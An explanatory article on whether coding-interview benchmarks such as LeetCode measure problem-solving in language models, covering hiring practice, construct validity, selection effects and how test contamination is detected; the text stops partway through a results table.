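# Why coding-interview benchmarks such as LeetCode may mismeasure problem-solving in AI systems

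## Coding-interview problems and how AI systems are tested on them

A coding-interview problem is a short algorithmic puzzle that a job candidate solves by writing a program, usually in under an hour. The puzzle states exactly what the program must do, and a computer checks the answer by running the program on test inputs. Software companies use these problems to screen applicants, many of whom practise on the website LeetCode. AI developers now use the same problems, along with harder ones from programming contests, to score language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

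Recent models score very highly on coding-interview problems, and researchers disagree about what that shows. A score can rise because a model has become better at solving problems, or because its training data included the test problems or close variants of them. A model may also have an ability that the test measures poorly, so flaws in the test do not show that the model cannot solve problems.

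### LeetCode and technical hiring

Microsoft pioneered the modern coding interview in the 1990s, and other large technology companies, including Amazon, adopted it. Candidates typically worked through a problem at a whiteboard while an interviewer watched. Some early questions were brain-teasers, such as why manhole covers are round, but by 2012 Microsoft and Google were asking fewer of them.

An industry grew up to prepare candidates for these interviews. Winston Tang (2024), in *AI cannot replace software engineers*, describes founding LeetCode after failing several interviews at top technology companies. Tang dates the site to 2011, though the company dates from 2015. He writes that millions of job candidates use it. Paying members can see questions that particular employers have asked. LeetCode also runs regular contests and tells users that anyone who can solve the contest problems is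 ready for an interview.

AI has begun to change the coding interviews from which its own tests were borrowed. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at the AI company Anthropic, dropped the coding round for one team because the company's model, Claude, beats most candidates at it. The article also cites a survey of 1,500 employers from the same month, in which 62.5% of those in the information sector still required a formal skills test from applicants. The trading firm Jane Street is trying out interviews with less code-writing, but according to its *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, most rounds will remain traditional ones without AI help.

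### What a problem contains

*LeetCodeDataset* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical LeetCode problem. The program receives an evenly spaced list of numbers with one value missing from the middle and must return that value. In the two examples provided, the list 5, 7, 11, 13 gives 9, and the list 15, 13, 12 gives 14. The problem then states the limits on the input (here, the list holds between 3 and 1,000 numbers) and provides a few lines of starter code that fix the program's name and inputs.

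The examples alone would be a weak test, since a program that always answers 9 passes the first one. So the site judges each submission on hidden tests, which are inputs and expected outputs that the solver does not see. According to LeetCode's *Start your Coding Practice*, these tests check corner cases as well as limits on running time and memory. A corner case for the missing-number puzzle would be the list 7, 7, 7, where the right answer is 7 but a program that looks for one gap wider than the rest finds none.

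Each problem also has topic tags and a difficulty label. Xia and colleagues say that easy problems require basic syntax and straightforward logic, medium ones require familiarity with classical algorithms, and hard ones require a combination of several algorithms or a mathematical insight. About half of the problems they collected were medium, and the rest were split evenly between easy and hard.

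LeetCode users publicly discuss solutions in the site's forums, and other people post whole collections of answers elsewhere. Xia and colleagues took the reference solutions for their dataset from public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and checked them on LeetCode. LeetCode had about 3,505 problems at the end of March 2025 and had been adding roughly 350 a year.

### A worked example

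In one example puzzle, the solver gets a list of up to 100,000 positive numbers and a limit k, and must find the length of the longest unbroken stretch whose sum is at most k.

The obvious method is to check every stretch. A list of n numbers has n(n + 1)/2 stretches, or 5,000,050,000 for 100,000 numbers. Even with a running total, so that each new stretch needs only one addition, the program takes about 5 billion steps. At 100 million steps a second, that is 50 seconds. Time limits in programming contests are often far shorter, and the program would fail them even though its answers are correct. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), for example, reproduces a Codeforces problem with a limit of two seconds.

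The "sliding window" method keeps track of a single stretch, the window. It extends the window to the right one number at a time, and whenever the sum goes over k it drops numbers from the left until the sum fits again. In Python the whole solution is short:

```python
def longest_stretch(nums, k):
    left = total = best = 0
    for right in range(len(nums)):
        total += nums[right]
        while total > k:
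            total -= nums[left]
            left += 1
        best = max(best, right - left + 1)
    return best
```

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, illustrates the method with the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and a limit of 6. The program first adds 3 and 1 to the window, for a sum of 4. Adding the 4 brings the sum to 8, so the program drops the 3, leaving 5. Adding the next 1 gives 6, with three numbers in the window. Adding the final 5 brings the sum to 11, so the program drops the 1 and the 4, leaving two numbers that sum to 6. The answer is 3, the length of the longest window within the limit.

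Each number enters the window once and leaves it at most once, so 100,000 numbers take at most 200,000 steps, about 25,000 times fewer than before. The shortcut works because the numbers are positive. Once the sum of a stretch exceeds k, extending the stretch only increases the sum, so the program can discard that starting point. If the list could contain negative numbers, a later one might bring the sum back under the limit, and the method would give wrong answers.

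The difficulty lies in spotting the method, since the code takes just nine lines. Li and colleagues call the step from knowing what a problem is to knowing how to solve it "a great leap", which is true for someone who has never seen a sliding window. An experienced solver may barely notice the step, because the word "positive" and the figure of 100,000 are both clues to the technique. The puzzle is also well known, so a passing program doesn't show whether its author invented the method or remembered it. AtCoder has set it as a question about bookshelves, with an official explanation labelled "Claude 4.5 Opus", and the USACO Guide, a teaching site for contestants, uses a version about reading books in a fixed number of minutes.

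### How a language model learns to solve them

Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, much of it code. Li and colleagues pre-trained AlphaCode, an early contest-solving system, on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub. After pre-training, the model wrote code fluently but could solve very few contest problems.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained further to imitate worked solutions. Li and colleagues found this step critical for contest problems. A model can also write these solutions. Xia and colleagues had one model write many candidate solutions to older LeetCode problems, kept those that passed the tests, and gave the model fragments of a correct answer as hints where it kept failing. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on about 2,600 of the resulting solutions.

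In reinforcement learning with tests as reward, the model attempts a problem without a solution to copy, a computer runs its program on test cases, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives LeetCode problems as an example of material suited to this method. For its next major model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained a version by reinforcement learning alone, using the sum of a reward for a correct answer and a reward for the required format. That version learned to write increasingly long reasoning before answering, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), DeepSeek then added a round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning.

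A model's training cutoff is the date after which no material went into its training data. A model cannot have memorised a problem that first appeared after that date, although it may well have seen similar ones. The cutoff has to cover every stage of training, because developers can add newer material after pre-training. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested its o1 model on Codeforces contests held after the cutoff for both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

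### The main families of test

In the simplest tests, the model writes one short function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best known of these, HumanEval, which has 164 problems, some of them comparable to simple interview questions. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, and therefore the training data, already contained solutions to many existing ones. Their model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that leading models now score 95% or more and that flaws in the test cause most of the remaining errors.

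Larger collections take existing problems from practice and contest sites. For *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems and labelled half of them "interview level". They based the label on the source websites' difficulty ratings, so employers may never have asked these questions. None of the models they tried fully solved even 1% of the interview-level test problems.

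Dated collections record when each problem first appeared, so testers can use only problems published after a model's training cutoff. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, began with 511 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and found signs that some models had trained on the older ones. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so they generated most of the tests for its problems themselves. Developers still report LiveCodeBench results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a model from NVIDIA, uses a version with 454 problems dated August 2024 to May 2025. But *BenchEvolver* (2026) counts 57 of 80 hard problems in that version as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models. It offers a harder replacement, on which scores ranged from 27.5% to 62.6%.

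The hardest problems come from programming contests. Developers test their models on problems from Codeforces, which runs regular online competitions, or from the two best-known olympiads, the IOI for school pupils and the ICPC for university teams. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports results on five ICPC contests from late 2025. With up to eight attempts per problem, the company's strongest model solved 73% and reached the gold-medal standard in all five contests.

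### Why developers use them

Researchers test AI systems on coding problems partly because the answers can be graded automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that judging generated text usually takes human graders, who are slow and expensive, whereas a program can be run on test cases. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution can also be automated, but it is misleading because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) recommends LeetCode for its clear problem statements, extensive tests and graded difficulty.

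Contest problems, which OpenAI calls "objectively gradable", are graded mechanically by hidden tests, so the results are only as reliable as those tests. In earlier datasets, Li and colleagues found that between 30% and 60% of the programs that passed were wrong. Adding more tests reduced the figure to 4% in their own collection.

The other attraction is that models can be compared with people. Codeforces gives each contestant a rating, as in chess, and a developer can estimate one for a model. *CodeElo* (2025) includes a table that converts ratings into percentiles of human users. In November 2024, a rating of 1,603 was at the 90th percentile. Percentiles are easy to understand, but they depend on which people are in the comparison. Li and colleagues estimated AlphaCode's rating at 1,238, ahead of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. In the *CodeElo* table,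 the same rating is at about the 61st percentile. In simulations of ten contests, AlphaCode finished slightly below the middle of the field on average. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because stronger contestants compete more often. All of these groups consist of people who choose to enter programming contests, which most programmers never do.

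## What a coding puzzle measures in people, and whether it carries over to machines

Ranking a model among human contestants is informative only if the test measures the same thing in both. Psychologists would treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the ability that its users take it to measure. They developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits, and the abilities of AI systems are similarly hard to observe. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes, and do not really care whether it does well on a particular mathematics test.

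Anyone who concludes from a high score on coding-interview problems that the solver is good at solving problems relies on three premises:

1. The solver worked the answers out and did not recall them.
2. Working them out takes general problem-solving ability.
3. That ability serves in other tasks.

When a candidate solves the sliding-window puzzle in ten minutes, the interviewer sees the same nine lines of code however she found the solution. She may have seen the puzzle last week. She may have practised so many like it that she recognized the method at once, in which case she has shown that she knows a technique and not much else. Or she may have invented the method on the spot and still be poor at finding a bug in a large program that somebody else wrote.

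A false premise weakens the evidence for a conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A candidate who saw the puzzle last week may also be a superb engineer, but the interviewer hasn't found out whether they are.

Employers need only that people who pass a coding interview do better at the job, on average, than people who fail, and the reason hardly matters. This is called predictive validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one aspect of construct validity. For example, three months of practice on LeetCode might be a sign of diligence even if every answer in the interview came from memory.

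### The effect of being watched

A coding interview measures more than coding, even in people. In 2020 Mahnaz Behroozi, then a doctoral student at North Carolina State University, and three colleagues published an experiment on how an interviewer's presence affects candidates. They gave 48 computer science students 30 minutes to solve one problem on a whiteboard. They randomly assigned 22 to work alone in a closed room and 26 to work beside an experimenter while explaining their thinking aloud (Behroozi, 2022, *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process*).

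The problem was to find the longest stretch of a string in which no letter repeats. For "abcabcbb" the answer is "abc". A sliding window that shrinks when a letter repeats works here too. The experimenters told the students that correctness mattered more than speed, so a slow program that checked every stretch was good enough. To pass, a program had to handle three test cases, which the students could see.

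Fourteen of the 22 students in the private room solved the problem, compared with 10 of the 26 who had an observer. The median student passed all three test cases in private and one under observation. Behroozi's summary that being watched cuts performance by more than half is based on those medians. The average score fell by only about 31%, from 2.29 to 1.58, a narrowly statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The observed students also reported more frustration and stress, and one described the strain of having to "think and talk and do code at the same time".

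That complaint also points to a weakness in the design. The students in the private room did not have to talk, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an audience from the effect of thinking aloud. The sample was also small. All four women who worked in private solved the problem and none of the women under observation did, but NC State's news release, *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills*, acknowledges that a larger study is needed to confirm the result.

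Still, random assignment should have made the two groups about equally able, and their scores differed a good deal. Part of an interview score therefore reflects how well someone performs while being watched. This source of error does not affect a language model, so comparing its pass rate with that of people in live interviews would put the people at a disadvantage that has little to do with problem-solving. Comparisons with people who solve problems alone at a computer avoid that flaw.

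The experiment also shows how hard it is to rule out recall. The puzzle appears in an interview-preparation book and on LeetCode, where users reported that companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft had asked it within the previous six months. None of the students mentioned having seen it before, but Behroozi accepts that some may have.

### Consistency and practice

A test cannot measure a stable ability very well if the same person's scores vary widely from one day to the next. Behroozi cites an analysis of more than a thousand practice interviews on interviewing.io, in which only about 20% of interviewees performed consistently from one interview to another. An internal Google study, by contrast, found that four interviews were enough to predict the company's decision on a candidate with 86% confidence. But as Behroozi notes, this shows how many interviews Google needs to reach a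 steady decision, not whether the decision is right. Interviewers could agree perfectly and still all be judging candidates on the wrong qualities.

Some evidence supports the puzzles. In an exploratory study of 32 software engineering students, also cited by Behroozi, those who solved coding challenges tended to have better exam grades and more programming experience. This is roughly what one would expect if the challenges measured programming ability, but students with better grades and more experience also tend to have seen more puzzles.

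Candidates believe that practice works. According to NC State, many try to spend weeks or months training for the interview rather than for the job. Stanford has offered a course on solving interview problems. Mekka Okereke, a senior manager at Google who has run interview workshops at historically Black colleges, recommends at least 40 practice interviews.

It is harder to say how much of a score comes from practice. These accounts show how much candidates prepare, but not how many more problems they solve as a result. Practice could also help in two ways. It might calm candidates' nerves, which would bring their scores closer to their real ability, or it might build up a stock of familiar puzzles, which would move their scores further from it. Okereke recommends the 40 sessions mainly for the first reason, but someone who works alone through a list of LeetCode problems probably gets more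 of the second benefit.

### Do interviews predict job performance?

Organizational psychologists describe how well a selection method predicts job performance with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 in which 0 means no linear relationship. This correlation is hard to estimate because a firm sees the job performance only of the people it hired. Suppose applicants score 1, 2, 3 or 4 on a test in equal numbers, and each person's later performance equals the score plus or minus one point at random. Across all applicants, the correlation between score and performance is about 0.75. If the firm hires only those who scored 3 or 4, the correlation among its employees is about 0.45. The test is as good as before, but the correlation is lower because it leaves out the low scorers the firm rejected.

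Psychologists call this restriction of range, and they usually adjust their estimates upwards to allow for it. In an influential 2022 analysis, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had made this adjustment incorrectly. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports that the revised estimates often differ considerably from the old ones. The most quoted result is that structured interviews, rather than cognitive ability, may be the strongest predictor of job performance, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP).

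A structured interview asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a common scale. Some coding interviews fit that description, but the finding gives them little support. It covers interviews for many kinds of job, and these interviews share a way of asking and scoring questions. An employer could ask a useless question in a structured way, so the claim that algorithmic puzzles pick out good engineers needs separate evidence.

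### Norvig's remark and the effect of selection

The best-known evidence on that point comes from Peter Norvig, an AI researcher at Google. In a talk that spread widely online in 2015, he said that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job" (quoted in *Berkson's paradox*, 2015). He suggested that contest winners are used to producing a solution fast and moving on, while a job may reward care.

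A simpler explanation does not require contest winners to have bad habits. Suppose contest skill and job skill are unrelated, each has a score of 1, 2 or 3, and all nine combinations are equally common among applicants. The firm adds the two scores and hires everyone with a total of at least 4.

| Contest skill | Job skill of the people hired | Average job skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 |
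| 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 |

Someone with a contest skill of 1 is hired only if they have the highest job skill, whereas someone with a contest skill of 3 is hired whatever their job skill. The average job skill among employees therefore falls from 3 to 2.5 to 2 as contest skill rises. The correlation between the two skills is −0.5 among employees, although it is 0 among applicants. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. A manager who looked only at employees would wrongly conclude that contests make people worse at their jobs.

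The effect can be strong enough to make a real advantage look like a disadvantage. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) describes simulations in which contest skill and the skill that matters at work are slightly positively correlated in the whole population. If a firm hires perfectly, the correlation among its employees is still positive, at almost 0.2. If the firm gives contests too much weight, the correlation among employees turns negative. It would then make sense for the firm to give contests less weight, not to avoid people who are good at them.

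Google may well have been in that position. Furrow (2017), in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, writes that the company overvalued contest results in the early 2000s. Furrow got an internship there after a single phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam, Google's own contest. Furrow, who later became Code Jam's engineering lead, also points out two problems with the study behind Norvig's remark. It used one label for everybody who mentioned a contest, so the winner of a major tournament counted the same as someone who had lost a minor regional round. And the negative number was one weight in a statistical model with many overlapping factors, where a single weight can be misleading.

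Norvig later withdrew the claim, explaining that the correlation had appeared in a small early dataset and disappeared when Google gathered more data. The pattern may therefore have been due to chance, with or without an effect from selection. Even a correlation near zero among employees would not show that the skill is useless, because a firm that selects heavily on a useful skill can make it look useless among the people it hires.

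### What changes when the solver is a machine

A detailed case against giving human tests to language models appeared soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced that the model had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found signs that GPT-4 had memorised some old Codeforces problems. They considered it a deeper problem that even a model that has never seen an exact question has seen many similar ones, because its training data are so large. "Memorization is a spectrum", they write, and a model can often answer questions with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. They credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity for bots.

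They add that professional exams draw their questions from a narrow range. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's daily work, so practicing on old exams can raise a score without making someone much better at the job. The exams also reward subject knowledge, which language models have in abundance, more than practical skills.

Most of this applies to coding puzzles as well. LeetCode's problems also come from a narrow range, and many need the same few techniques. But a coding puzzle requires relatively little factual knowledge, and the answer is a working program, a small piece of what programmers make. Solving a puzzle is therefore closer to programming than answering a bar exam question is to representing a client.

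If a model can pass a test by shallow means, a pass is weak evidence of deep reasoning. It does not show that the model reasons shallowly, and evidence that it does can go out of date quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a business school exam question on which small changes of detail that would not have fooled a person misled ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. A commenter on their essay reported that GPT-4 answered the same prompt correctly every time in a brief trial. That result does not make passing such a test stronger evidence of deep reasoning if shallow means are enough to pass it.

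Even if nothing has been memorised, a puzzle score is weaker evidence of a language model's other abilities than of a person's. Interviewers know that someone who can write a correct sliding window in ten minutes can almost certainly also read an error message, ask a sensible question about an unclear instruction and notice when a result looks absurd. The interview does not test these abilities because, in people, they usually come with the one it does test. A language model learns in a different way, so although it could have all of these abilities, there is no guarantee that they come together.

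### Do people not rely on memory too?

The obvious objection is that human candidates do much the same thing. They work through old problems, learn the standard techniques and hope to recognize one of them in the interview. If recall makes a model's score misleading, many human candidates' interview results should be misleading too.

The reply is right that remembering a technique is part of expertise, and nobody expects a candidate to reinvent the sliding window. But recall undermines the score when the solver remembers the answer to the particular problem, or has practised a copy so close that there is nothing left to work out. There is no obvious place to draw the line between these two kinds of recall, for people or for models.

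Job candidates practice on far fewer problems than a model can train on. A candidate who solved ten LeetCode problems a week for a year would have done 520, or about 15% of those on the site in March 2025. A model can train on all of them, along with their published solutions. When a candidate passes, there's a reasonable chance that the problem was new to them, but when a model solves an older problem, it's safer to assume that the model had seen it before.

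In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from efficiency at acquiring new skills, and argues that intelligence is this efficiency. A developer can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so a high score does not show how well the system would cope with something unfamiliar. Judging that requires considering what the system knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

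For example, suppose two solvers each pass 70 out of 100 new problems, one after practising on 200 and the other after practising on 20,000. They are equally skilled, but if they began with similar knowledge, the first has learned far more from each problem and seems more likely to solve a type of puzzle that neither has met. On this view, a coding-interview score is flawed because it records how many problems a solver passed but not how many it practised on. A person's score omits the amount of practice too, but an interviewer can roughly estimate it, since no candidate has had time to practise on 20,000 problems.

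Efficiency is open to fair objections as a standard. Somebody who needs a program written has no reason to care how many examples the writer studied, and a system that learned slowly but learned a great deal may be more useful than a quick learner that knows little. Efficiency is also hard to measure. Developers seldom publish a full list of their training data, and it is unclear whether the human total should include only the hours on LeetCode or also twenty years of school and everyday reasoning. Chollet's distinction matters most for the claim that a model will do well on tasks unlike those it trained on, and much less for the claim that it can solve coding puzzles.

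### How well AI researchers check their own tests

Coding puzzles are not the only AI tests that may not measure the intended ability. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed test for language models, and had 29 experts review them. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the articles reported uncertainty or used statistical tests when comparing results. The review leaves out many tests that companies published without peer review, and a test may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

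One of their examples is the AIME, an American mathematics contest that does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would be a poor guide to how it handles the same kind of problem with larger numbers. People who write coding-interview problems similarly adapt them to the interview. They mostly leave out long tasks, vague requests and decisions with no single right answer, for practical reasons unrelated to what problem-solving is.

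Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, though leaked questions have probably inflated the scores, and they ask for greater clarity when people use the results as evidence of logical reasoning in general. The same verdict seems about right for LeetCode problems. They are a reasonable test of whether a system can solve LeetCode problems, but it is disputed whether they measure problem-solving more broadly.

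Researchers can check such a stretch with data. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, a model's rank on one reasoning test should match its rank on other reasoning tests more closely than its rank on knowledge tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 53 models and 56 tests, eight of which they later set aside as unsuitable. The reasoning and knowledge tests ranked the models in much the same way. The researchers then tried to predict individual answers, first assuming that each model had a single ability across a pair of tests, then that it had a separate ability for each. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, assuming separate abilities for a reasoning test and a knowledge test improved accuracy by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 gained for two reasoning tests.

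So labeling a test "reasoning" is weaker evidence of what it measures than it appears to be. The study's four capability labels did not include coding, but there is no reason to expect "problem-solving" to be a more reliable label for a set of puzzles.

One possible explanation is that some models are better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues did not separate out this general ability, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Kearns, using a different collection of results, found that the dominant factor behind test scores seems to be largely a proxy for model size. If so, a strong puzzle score may indicate a large model that would also do well on many other tests. The score would then help predict performance elsewhere without showing much about what the puzzles themselves measure.

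Desai and colleagues also found that tests in the same format tended to rank models similarly, and that a shared format predicted this agreement more strongly than a shared subject did. Much of the effect came from tests graded by another language model, so it may be weaker for coding problems, which don't need such a grader. Even so, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces pose the same kind of task and grade it in the same way, so a model's success on all three is poor evidence of an ability that extends beyond that kind of task.

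### Employers change their interviews

Employers have begun to change the interviews as well. Google has run a pilot in which candidates may use Gemini, its AI model, and Meta has introduced an AI-assisted coding interview. Felix Rieseberg, a manager at Anthropic, dropped the coding round in October 2026. TechSpot reports that, in his experience, watching a candidate define a problem and reach a neat solution was a weak but real predictor of how that person would do on the team, until Claude recently became good at such exercises. Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement, and for now looks through applicants' portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and careful thought.

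A model's success could spoil an interview for people in two ways. First, candidates might secretly use the model, so the employer scores the model's work instead of theirs. Supervision addresses this, and around 70% of employers in the October survey that TechSpot cites had moved their skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions. They presumably still think the tests measure something in people. Second, the skill itself may have become less valuable because an engineer can now hand that part of the work to a machine. Supervision does not solve this problem, which seems closer to Rieseberg's reason for giving up the coding round.

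Rieseberg's decision to end the coding interview shows that, in one manager's judgement, solving puzzles no longer indicates that a candidate is worth hiring. It is weak evidence for some commentators' view that Claude has caught up with the engineers, because the team still hires engineers and looks for other qualities in them. It also doesn't show that Claude lacks those qualities, since the coding round was never designed to test them.

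Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, told Rieseberg that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, because she learns more about their coding skills that way. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly called on researchers to study professionals doing their jobs with AI tools instead of holding contests between a professional and a bot. An interview that includes a coding agent is closer to how many programmers now work, but it scores the person and the model together. An employer who wants to know what the person contributed has to separate that from the model's work.

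## Contamination: test problems in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data contained the test problems, their solutions or close copies of either. The model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers usually have only indirect evidence of contamination. Even clear evidence would not show that the model needed to have seen the problems or solutions in training to solve them.

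### From exact copies to new stories

Contamination comes in grades. For the sliding-window puzzle, the training data might contain:

- an exact copy of the problem statement
- a reworded copy, such as a paraphrase or a translation
- a published solution or a forum discussion, with or without the statement
- the same problem under another story, such as AtCoder's version about bookshelves or the USACO Guide's version about reading books.

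Types of contamination are hard to rank by severity. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2024) separates cases where only the question leaked from cases where the answer leaked too. For a coding puzzle, working code alone probably helps a model more than the question alone.

Leaked test problems can inflate a model's score even when they have been reworded. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) counts paraphrased, translated and reformatted items as leaked. It cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) reached the level of GPT-4 after training on reworded test items.

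A test problem that repeats a training problem with a different story is harder to classify. A solver who knows the bookshelf puzzle and recognizes the book-reading puzzle as the same problem has done some of the thinking the test is meant to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* has a separate category for items that are new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that a model can skip the intended reasoning. These items have not leaked, so the question is how much credit a model deserves for knowing that type of problem.

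### Why interview problems are so exposed

LeetCode's problems and their published solutions are easy to gather in bulk. For LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues wrote programs to collect LeetCode's contest problems and users' solutions, and a developer gathering training data could do the same. On Codeforces, competitors' solutions and the "hidden" test cases appear online after each contest, according to *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023).

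Developers include some of this material in training on purpose. Jain and colleagues say that pre-training for the StarCoder models included competition problems. They also quote the developers of DeepSeek-Coder, who noticed that models scored higher on LeetCode contests from July and August 2023 and acknowledged that those problems might have leaked into the training data.

Precautions against contamination have a poor record. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand, but once the problems were public, they could be copied as easily as any others. Ravaut and colleagues list HumanEval among the tests that overlapped heavily with the training data of GPT-4 and, later, of Qwen-2.5-Coder. BIG-bench, another test collection, includes a marker string in every file so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training, but some of the collection still ended up in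 GPT-4's training data. Roberts and colleagues point out that a marker works only if developers look for it and act on it.

### Searching the training data for matches

A developer can search its own training data for the test problems. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the procedure that OpenAI used for GPT-4:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the test problems and the training text, leaving only letters and digits.
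2. Pick three strings of 50 characters at random from each test problem, or use the whole problem if it is shorter than that.
3. Count the problem as contaminated if any of the three strings appears in the training text.
4. Discard the contaminated problems and calculate the score again.

Searching the training data for 50-character strings from a test problem catches little besides exact copies. Suppose a web page contains a copy of a 1,000-character problem with every 40th character changed. Every 50-character string then contains a changed character, so none of the 951 possible strings matches. The problem would count as clean, although 97.5% of the text is identical. Real edits are less regular, but new names, new numbers and a few different words can have the same effect if they break up every run of 50 letters, which is about ten words.

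Another weakness is that three randomly chosen strings can miss a partial copy. If a page copies only the first 200 characters of that problem, there is about a 60% chance that none of the three strings matches, and if it copies half the problem, the chance is still about 15%. The procedure can also raise false alarms. The stock phrase "You may assume that each input would have exactly one solution" has 52 letters, which is enough to produce a match between two unrelated puzzles.

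Other developers have used different rules. According to Ravaut and colleagues, OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for matching runs of 13 words. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the training data. Meta's rule for Llama 2 allowed a matching passage to differ in up to four places, which helps detect text with scattered changes but not a thorough paraphrase. None of these rules finds a solution posted without the question, and Roberts and colleagues note that people often share code that way.

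Several developers have compared scores with and without the flagged items and concluded that contamination hardly matters. The differences were mostly small for GPT-3 and PaLM, and OpenAI reported very little effect on GPT-4's results. But this comparison can underestimate the effect of contamination if the search misses leaked problems. Suppose that 50 of 100 problems leaked, and that a model solves 90% of the leaked problems and 40% of the others. Its score is 65%. If the search finds only ten of the leaked problems, the model still scores 62% on the remaining 90, and the developer concludes that leaks added three points when they actually added 25.

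Controlled experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers add the test material to the training data themselves. Ravaut and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2, a small early model, with and without material from four tests. Including the test material clearly raised scores on all four. The Llama 2 search rule did not reliably find the added items.

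A better way to search is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what texts are about. Two texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings even if they share few words. The developers of Microsoft's phi-1 model found that comparing embeddings worked for code, whereas matching strings of words missed programs with the same logic. Yang and colleagues used embeddings to find the training items closest to each test item, then asked GPT-4 whether any of them was too close. Their method found far more reworded copies than earlier methods did. Somebody still has to decide how close is too close, and Narayanan and Kapoor say there is "no objective answer".

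### Comparing old problems with new ones

Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, but they can run a time-split test, which compares the model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the older problems and those problems are no easier, memorization is the likely reason. When a developer does not publish a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date instead.

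The best-known early result concerns GPT-4, whose training data cutoff was September 2021. In March 2023, Horace He, who helped create the APPS collection, reported that the model had solved all ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the ten successes had been randomly distributed among the twenty problems, the chance of all ten being old would be 1 in 184,756. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the recent problems might have been harder.

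Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September. They don't say how many problems they tried, but the problems are unlikely to have become so much harder in a week. When they gave GPT-4 the title of a problem, it responded with a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, but got the round number wrong by one. The model had no internet access, so it must have memorised something about the problem, though not necessarily the solution.

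OpenAI used recent problems in its own Codeforces test of GPT-4, so contamination did not inflate the result. The model received a rating of 392, which put it in the bottom 5% of users.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, repeated the comparison with almost 5,000 Codeforces problems. The older problems run from October 2010 to September 2021 and the newer ones from October 2021 to November 2023.

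| Difficulty rating | Solved in a single attempt: older | Solved in a single attempt: newer | Solved at least once in five: older | Solved at least once in five: newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 81.4% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 20.1% |
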